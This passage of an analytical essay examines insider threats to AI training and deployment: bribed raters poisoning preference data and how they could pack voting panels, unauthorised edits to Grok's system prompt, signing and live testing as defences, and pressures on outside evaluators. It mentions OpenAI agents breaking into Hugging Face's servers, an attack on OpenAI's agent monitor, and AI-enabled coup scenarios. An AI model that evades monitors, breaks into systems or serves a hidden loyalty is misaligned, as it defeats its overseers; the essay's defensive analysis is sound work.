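Identity checks tie an account to a real person, which makes it harder to get hired under a false name or open ten accounts. They also give investigators someone to question if the ratings turn out to be corrupt, but they don't stop a verified worker who has been bribed. Outlier's workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to the verification firm Persona, according to Bot Mutiny, and the platform repeats the checks, according to the complaints against Scale AI. Repeating them is useful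 for security because a worker who passes once could rent or sell the account, and a stranger's ratings would then arrive under a verified name. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google products, complained to Communications Workers of America that companies treat raters as "little more than employee ID numbers", and a vendor that knows its workers only as numbers would struggle to notice that someone else was using an account.

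Test questions are comparisons for which the vendor already knows the right answer. The vendor mixes them in with the other comparisons and checks how each rater does on them. They are very effective against carelessness. A rater who clicks at random between two answers has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten in a row, and one who always picks the worse answer fails the first.

Checking raters with test tasks whose answers are known works much less well against someone who lies selectively. Suppose one task in twenty is a test, and a corrupt rater lies only on a subject that makes up 1 per cent of the work. If the tests are spread evenly over all subjects, only one task in 2,000 will be a test that the rater gets wrong on purpose. Over 2,700 tasks, the average number of exchanges per person on Anthropic's platforms, the rater would deliberately fail one or two tests. An honest rater who slips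 up on 5 per cent of tests would fail six or seven. The vendor can easily remedy this by putting more of its tests on the subjects where a wrong answer would do most harm. It can't write a good test for everything, though, because raters also judge warmth and tact, where there may be no agreed right answer.

Many projects therefore add human reviewers. On the OpenAI projects that Cox describes, some contractors check the work of others. Their instructions forbid AI detection software, which OpenAI's documents call unreliable, so they look for patterns across a person's work, such as repetitive wording or suspicious speed. In the Slack channels, reviewers post examples and ask one another whether AI wrote them, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

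These reviewers are looking for work that no human did, so they may miss a corrupt rater who reads both answers carefully and then deliberately picks the wrong one. Cox reports that raters on Project Lily must first summarise what the user wanted, then critique the replies as well as score them, which gives reviewers slightly more to go on. A corrupt rater there has to justify a dishonest score, and a reviewer who knows the subject may see that the reasons are weak. But the reviewers are contractors too, and bribing one could be worth more than bribing a rater, since a reviewer can approve several people's bad work or have honest raters removed.

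### Why a majority vote depends on who picks the panel

A developer that doesn't want to trust any single rater can give the same comparison to several people and take the majority view. Suppose a share p of raters always answer wrongly and the rest always answer rightly. If the developer draws three raters at random from a large pool, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are corrupt:

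P(three) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For a panel of five, at least three must be corrupt:

P(five) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If 5 per cent of raters are corrupt, a single rater is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a panel of three is wrong 0.73 per cent of the time, and a panel of five 0.12 per cent.

| Corrupt share of the pool | One rater wrong | Panel of three wrong | Panel of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
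| 5% | 5% | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Taking a majority vote among several raters helps a lot when corrupt raters are rare, but the benefit shrinks quickly as they become common. If more than half are corrupt, voting makes the results worse. This share should be measured among the raters who might receive a particular comparison, so a vendor with very few dishonest workers overall could still have a corrupt majority among the handful who read Estonian or understand nuclear engineering.

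The formula already assumes the worst case for corrupt raters' answers, which is that they all give the same wrong one. The protection comes from assigning raters to panels at random. If the corrupt 5 per cent can arrange to be on the same panels, they need only two of the three places to decide an item, so they have enough places to decide 7.5 per cent of all items. That is ten times as many as under random assignment, and they can pick which ones. With panels of five they could decide 8.3 per cent, about seventy times as many as under random assignment. Larger panels therefore give hardly any protection against raters who can choose their panels.

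One corrupt supervisor might be enough to control a whole panel of raters, because a vendor may send an entire batch to one team in one office. If one team in twenty has such a supervisor, who tells everyone how to answer, 5 per cent of panels are wrong, however many people sit on them. One person who controls several rented accounts can also fill several places on a panel, which is the best argument for identity checks on rating platforms.

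Project Lily's workers choose tasks from a dashboard, but according to Cox they see the user's prompt only after they click. This limits their choice of subject if they must finish any task they open. If they can instead return tasks until they find a subject they like, they can concentrate their ratings on it, and the poisoning experiments suggest that concentration matters more than the total number of ratings.

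Voting helps even less when raters write their own prompts. The rater chooses the subject and usually judges the replies as they come, so nobody else rates them unless the developer sends the transcript to another person. This is common. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of the 50,000 people on Anthropic's platforms could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers. Such conversations are useful because a model trained only on prepared questions would be worse at real conversation. The developer can still have other people re-rate a random sample of the transcripts, with a larger share of those on sensitive subjects.

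Honest raters can also make the same mistake. In the union survey, 87 per cent of respondents said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. If none of the five raters on a panel can tell which of two medical answers is correct, they may all choose the one that sounds more confident, and their error will appear in the data as a consensus.

Random panels are affordable, at least for ordinary comparisons. If raters earn $15 an hour and spend five minutes on each comparison, a million comparisons cost $1.25 million in wages with one rater per item, $3.75 million with three, and $6.25 million with five, before the vendor's fee. These sums are modest beside the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, and a developer could avoid most of the expense by using panels only where a dishonest answer would be dangerous. Specialists cost more, and there are fewer of them.

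### What the checks cost the workers

Monitoring workers is more controversial than checking their work. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers record the keystrokes and mouse movements of Outlier's workers every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be used to reconstruct a video of the whole work session. In the complaints, noyb also calls the face checks invasive and says that Outlier repeats them without explaining why. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. It says that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*.

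*KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* (Nag, 2026) reports that workers interviewed for a French study often had to give their employer biometric data. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) covers accusations that Outlier attracts people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work and passes their data to third parties without consent.

Some of this monitoring could help a defender. A recording of a session might show that a rater pasted in a critique from elsewhere or never scrolled through the second answer. The recording is much weaker evidence that a rater deliberately chose the wrong answer, because doing so can take the same time and clicks as an honest choice.

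The data can also put raters at risk, because a store of identity documents, face videos and working habits would help anyone who wanted to impersonate or threaten them. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a further allegation that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook were running while freelancers worked. Such trackers have no obvious benefit for the quality of ratings. If the allegation is right, outside companies can learn who does this job, which a security-minded employer would normally try to keep private.

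Low pay might make raters easier to bribe, though the cost of bribes isn't the main obstacle to an attack. The fifty corrupt raters in the earlier example would earn a combined $62,500 in wages for the corrupted work, so an attacker could double their pay for it with another $62,500. Better wages would make bribes more expensive and give raters more to lose, but a state or a large criminal group could still afford the attack.

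The attacker's harder task is keeping fifty people quiet. If each independently had even a 5 per cent chance of reporting the offer, the chance that nobody did would be about 8 per cent. Relying on such reports costs almost nothing, but it depends on raters knowing whom to tell and expecting to keep their jobs afterwards. The Communications Workers of America says restrictive non-disclosure agreements make workers afraid to speak up. Contractors whose main contact with the company is through unexplained face scans also have little reason to think it would welcome a report.

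Poor conditions also lead to rushed work, and the honest mistakes in it make it hard to notice a few dozen deliberate errors that would stand out in careful work. More than half of the surveyed workers who had a target time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. It is less certain whether better treatment would reduce sabotage. Just over half of the respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent thought it would replace their own. A pay rise might not do much about either grievance.

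Intrusive checks on raters don't seem worthwhile beyond a solid identity check at hiring and an occasional repeat to catch accounts now used by someone else. Random assignment, panels drawn from more than one vendor and test questions on sensitive subjects protect better against a corrupt rater, and they don't require recording keystrokes.

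## Staff who can edit a live system's instructions

An engineer who can edit the system prompt can influence a model more directly than a dishonest rater can, because the rater's judgements compete with thousands of honest ones and their effect must then survive training. Each time a user sends a message, the service combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into one text, which the model continues. A new line in the prompt therefore takes effect with the next message anyone sends. Developers also train models to follow the system prompt over the user when the two conflict, so users can't easily undo a bad instruction.

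The editor needs no computing power and little technical skill, because the instructions are mostly ordinary prose. But a system prompt is much easier to inspect than training data, since any colleague can open the file and read it. An instruction also can't make the model do anything it isn't already able to do. Two incidents in 2025 at xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok, illustrate what one unapproved edit can do.

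### Two unapproved edits to Grok

In February 2025, within about a week of releasing Grok 3, xAI had to remove an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users of the social network X had found it because xAI let them read Grok's prompt, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, believing it would help. He didn't name the employee but said they used to work at OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

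Babuschkin said that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. Nolan does not say when the original edit was made, so it is unclear whether the line was live for hours or days. Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should". That is half right, because members of the public did catch the edit, but only after it had gone live, and nobody inside the company seems to have caught it first. Babuschkin promised to keep the prompts open but announced no new measures.

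A far more conspicuous edit followed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it, in answers about unrelated subjects. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists such answers to questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the changing name of HBO's streaming service. The broadcaster CNBC tried Grok and got the same kind of reply.

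Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. She told Newsday (2025) that the replies kept making nearly identical points, although a chatbot's answers normally vary. She concluded that somebody had written the response in by hand and mistakenly made it come up much more often than intended.

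Fixes came the same day, so the change was live for less than 21 hours. xAI issued a statement late the next day, which VentureBeat printed in full. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that someone had circumvented the existing code review for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

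The company withheld most of what another developer would want to know, including the wording of the edit, who made it, why, and how it got past the review. Engadget adds that the company didn't say what happened to the staff involved. Some coverage instead quoted Grok's replies, which attributed the edit to a "rogue employee" and included a joke that Musk wouldn't need to sneak around. These replies are worthless as evidence because a chatbot has no special access to information about who edited its prompt.

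There is no public evidence that anyone bribed or threatened these employees, and a bribed engineer would probably have been more careful. People noticed the May edit because it was clumsy. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have lasted for weeks, since users who ask about a contentious subject expect a contentious answer.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a software update, which it said had unexpectedly restored old instructions and been active for 16 hours. By that account no one had acted without the company's authorization, but instructions had again reached the model without anyone properly checking them. They came through surrounding code, so a careful review of the main prompt file would not have been enough to catch them.

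### When the order comes from the top

The checks xAI promised in May are suited to stopping someone who breaks the company's rules, and do much less against someone who sets them. Banerjee and Aarne warn about executives who override controls and claim a business need. Their warning applies especially well to system prompts, because executives have ordinary reasons to change them. If a chief executive asks for a line about a political topic, staff may see the request as just a boss's opinion about the product.

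Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders may influence the internal reviews that are supposed to restrain them. They cite the blood-testing company Theranos, the energy trader Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest parallel. Its cars had software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test, which is close to what a backdoor does. The fraud went on for years until outside researchers exposed it by measuring exhaust on the road. Theranos and Enron mostly involved lying to investors and customers, which has less to do with hidden behaviour in a product.

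In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend the worry about leaders to the seizure of state power. They point out that even a dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can stop a coup if enough of them refuse to take part. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that protection. The systems might be openly loyal to an institution's leaders or have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A small group might also keep the most powerful capabilities to itself. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

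A system prompt is better suited to making an AI openly loyal to someone than secretly loyal. A president whose government runs on AI agents could have staff instruct them to put presidential orders first. Officials could read the instruction, but that wouldn't matter if they agreed with it or were afraid to object. Someone who needed secrecy would do better to corrupt the AI's training, because one colleague who read the prompt could expose the instruction.

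All of this is a forecast. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The edits to Grok embarrassed xAI for a few days. They are evidence that a developer can lose control of its own prompt, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone could take over a country.

The objection that too many people would have to stay silent is a good one against an elaborate plot, but much weaker against an edit to a prompt that only three people know about. If each has the same 5 per cent chance of speaking up as each of the fifty bribed raters in the earlier example, there is an 86 per cent chance that all three keep quiet. They may not even think there is anything to report. The objection also gets weaker as AI takes over more of the work, which is the trend that worries Davidson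 and colleagues.

Owners can also fairly claim the right to decide what their products say. A newspaper's proprietor can choose its editorial line, and nobody calls that sabotage. An integrity attack is by definition unauthorised, so a political slant that the owner orders through the proper process doesn't count as one. Banerjee and Aarne concede that the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is already blurred in human organisations. The law is unsettled even for junior staff. Banerjee and Aarne believe that nobody has tested in court whether the main US computer-crime statute covers an employee who subverts a model using access they were allowed to have.

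Disclosure seems a better test than ownership. If a company publishes an instruction to favour its owner's politics, users know about the slant and can go elsewhere. But if it gives the same instruction privately and advertises the product as neutral, it deceives them, whoever approved the edit. A consistent slant is fairly easy to find, because a tester can ask political questions repeatedly and compare the answers, though people will still disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

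### A customer that distrusts the developer

The US military's dispute with Anthropic brought a related question to court, namely whether a customer can treat a developer's influence over its own model as a security risk. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

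Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's under secretaries, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael was also negotiating the contract. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

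The Pentagon used two laws, and each led to a case in a different court. Anthropic won the first in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026) and lost the other in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
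|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on defence purchasing, now section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose tampering counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | Nothing suggested that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and the government was punishing it for criticism | The Pentagon had ample support for finding that Claude posed a risk the law covers |

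The district court in California found that Anthropic couldn't do what Michael feared. By then, both sides accepted that the company can't access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Such a model doesn't change on its own. Anthropic can only offer a newly trained replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving it. Anthropic also can't see what military users type, and it has no technical way to enforce its two restrictions, which exist only in the contract.

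The government's lawyers then argued instead that the real danger was a malicious update. The judge accepted that a supplier might try this, but added that many defence software companies could do so undetected. Anthropic differed from them only because it had asked questions and publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The judge also doubted that officials believed their own warning, because two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive to say "we are very close here".

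The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to Anthropic's open control over Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed. One of these refusals seems less serious in the California ruling, which says that it involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

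The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. It argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if the vendor has no wish to sabotage it. This is a reasonable concern about dependence, and it would apply to any AI supplier. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the government can decline to buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

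The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

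Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with anything, so the case is not evidence that developers do this to their customers. It is most useful for its detailed description of how a wary customer can run someone else's model. The Pentagon kept a fixed copy on its own systems and tested every replacement, which blocked the quick method that someone at xAI used in May 2025. A developer could still tamper with the model more slowly, through training, and the tests might well miss a backdoor.

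This arrangement also moves power to the customer. Davidson and colleagues name heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters, and think a developer's restrictions could be a safeguard. A model therefore doesn't necessarily become safer when its developer loses influence over it.

### Checking what a running model has received

Most customers use a model on the developer's servers and can't check its instructions themselves. Publishing the prompt is the easiest remedy, and it worked in February 2025. It also lets people debate instructions that the company did approve. When xAI put Grok's prompt on GitHub that May, Newsday found an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

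Publishing a prompt on GitHub doesn't prove that the running model receives the same text. Someone could change the live prompt and leave the public copy alone, or add instructions through other code, as happened by accident in July. Users can ask a chatbot to recite its prompt, but it may misquote the text or be instructed to keep it private. No one has independently confirmed that Grok's published prompts have always matched the live ones, so xAI's promise is hard to assess. Publication can also help people find ways around a model's safety rules. A developer worried about this could publish all but the sensitive parts and show the full text to outside evaluators.

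Signed configurations address unapproved edits more directly. Software first computes a fingerprint of the approved prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. An authorised person then signs the fingerprint with a secret digital key. Before a server loads a prompt, it computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature. If an engineer has edited the live file without approval, the two won't match, and the server rejects the prompt with an error message. The server can also require signatures from two people, so that one stolen key isn't enough to approve a change.

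Signing a system's instructions only works if it covers everything that can add to them, including forgotten old code. Some of the text a model receives, such as search results and other people's posts, changes all the time, so nobody can sign it in advance. Signing also doesn't check whether an instruction is good, so if the people with the keys approve a slanted prompt because their boss wants it, the server will load it.

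The same technique can protect the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one. They think the most promising defence is to sign the weights and check the signature at every stage of development. Remote attestation would let outsiders check too. A secure chip in the server records the fingerprints of the software, weights and prompt that the server has loaded, and signs the record with a key the operator can't extract. A customer or evaluator can then compare the record with the approved list. Large services run on many thousands of machines and change their prompts often, so this would take considerable engineering. Attestation also wouldn't detect a model that someone poisoned before it was approved.

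Developers should therefore test the behaviour of the live system as well. The simplest way is to send it sample questions around the clock and look for odd answers. If an edit affects a share q of answers, the chance that n random questions reveal it is:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an edit like the one in May spoiled a fifth of all answers, twenty random questions would catch it 99 per cent of the time, so an automatic test could raise the alarm within minutes. If an edit affected only one answer in 10,000, a thousand random questions would miss it about nine times out of ten. February's instruction was narrower than May's, because it mattered only when someone asked about misinformation. Testers can catch narrow edits much more often by guessing which subjects an attacker would care about, starting with obvious ones such as the company's owner and its political interests. If the edit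 changes half the answers on one of those subjects, ten questions on that subject will almost certainly produce at least one altered answer.

Signatures and regular testing together should stop most rogue engineers and people using stolen passwords, at a modest cost. They would do little to stop a chief executive who can replace the people holding the keys or tell the testers to ignore a result. To restrain such an executive, a developer would have to give an outsider one of the keys, or at least the fingerprints and the right to publish a mismatch. To make a secret change, the executive would then have to win over or remove the outsider too.

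## Outside evaluators and pressure on their independence

Outside evaluators affect an AI system only through what other people decide after reading their findings, because they can't change the model's weights or edit its system prompt. A bad result may lead a developer to postpone a release or strengthen a safeguard, and a good one may persuade a regulator to leave the company alone. In October 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported in its *Updates* on a three-week attack on the monitor that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its own AI agents. One METR employee and one from the research group Redwood Research found several new weaknesses. If someone had paid the pair to keep quiet, OpenAI would have gone on trusting a faulty monitor, even though nobody had tampered with the monitor or the model.

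A corrupt evaluator could also raise a false alarm, perhaps to help a rival delay the developer's release, but the developer would contest the finding and demand the evidence. False reassurance is more dangerous because the developer is happy to hear it and few other people have the access to check it.

That access has become deeper. OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, but many outside tests covered only the final version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that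 OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Apollo traces the problem to a much earlier stage of development than final tests cover. Evaluators can work at that stage only if the developer lets them in.

### The access arrangements of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which quotes Amodei's pledge.

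Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication.

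OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

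Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail, and states that they are not comparable to employee-like access.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, but Anthropic supplies free use of its models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Selected models, tests and records, for staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
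| Control over the report | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
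| How access ends | At Anthropic's discretion, according to Gyges | After six weeks, with a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. But Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so executives can't use redactions to keep a bad result from the committee.

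These developers can put more pressure on METR by threatening its access to their models than by threatening its budget. METR relies mainly on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. It could presumably use that money to buy the computing time that developers now provide free, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

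Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but a company that might later sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Individual evaluators who hope to work for the developer later have a similar but smaller incentive. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which in other industries delay an auditor's move to a client.

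Gyges raises three objections to METR, starting with its lack of independence. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees, as METR has disclosed. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. This last objection is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

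METR has still criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it published a review concluding that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as very low (METR, 2026). It is harder to predict how METR would behave if one of its findings threatened to delay a major release.

### What one assessment contained

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far of what deep access can produce. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and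 use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on tasks with clear instructions about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR published this range, but a biased or captured evaluator could have picked a convenient figure from it and defended every step without falsifying anything.

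Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that might help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. AP (2026) reported the headline finding the same day. The public has to take METR's judgement largely on trust, so anyone who corrupted METR could mislead many people.

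A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares Anthropic's claims with its private evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that the private version was less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a figure above two plausible overall. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. An outsider without access to the private version would have had trouble spotting the difference.

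METR's reviews can also examine redactions. For an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) read the unredacted text, asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and assessed whether the stated reasons for the redactions were sound. Such a review makes it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result by calling it confidential, if the reviewer is honest.

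### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them, and this became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company didn't say what the information was or who had received it.

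ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' side, which they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. On 9 October OpenAI replied that the dismissals followed a breach of trust and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

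In both accounts, the researchers dealt with outsiders. The accounts differ on whether this broke the rules and on OpenAI's motive. Both could be partly right, since a researcher can share something in good faith that a company's rules forbid. Outside observers can't settle the matter without knowing what was exchanged. Nobody has alleged that METR was bribed or did anything wrong.

The dismissals could still weaken METR's work if other employees become afraid to talk to it. An evaluator with access to every document may miss a problem that only a worried engineer would know to mention. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their departure had already discouraged open disagreement.

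METR has continued to work with OpenAI. The November agreements set rules for evaluators' contact with OpenAI staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to speak to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to Mowshowitz, some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

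Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

Employees on an approved list know that they may talk to evaluators, which might have prevented the October dispute. The list also makes it harder for someone to pose as an evaluator. But it lets managers see who is talking. OpenAI could keep most of the list's advantages by letting evaluators choose some of the names.

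### A trial with factory auditors

The best experimental evidence on captured reviewers comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution for the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial there with 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements (back-checking), and in the second year they added a bonus for accuracy.

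Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories responded by polluting less. The same auditors reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, so personal honesty was evidently a poor safeguard when the client could hire someone more agreeable the next year.

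The researchers made these changes together, so the trial shows little about how much each one contributed. Central payment is the easiest to apply to AI. METR already achieves part of the same aim by refusing developers' money, although donors may have interests of their own. A levy on developers, distributed by a public body, could pay for evaluators who can't raise $71 million, but developers would still control access. Gujarat's factories had to submit to an audit, whereas AI developers let these evaluators in under voluntary pledges. Legal duties could make this access compulsory.

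Random assignment is harder because there are so few qualified evaluators. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the four organisations at OpenAI have different specialities, so they can't simply swap places. If only three organisations could do a job, random assignment would still give a developer the same one as last time in a third of cases. Drawing lots within an assessment is more practical, for example to choose which training records evaluators read and which employees they interview. Developers could also agree to reject individual evaluators only for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest, the three grounds that Transluce lists for OpenAI's screening of Transluce's staff.

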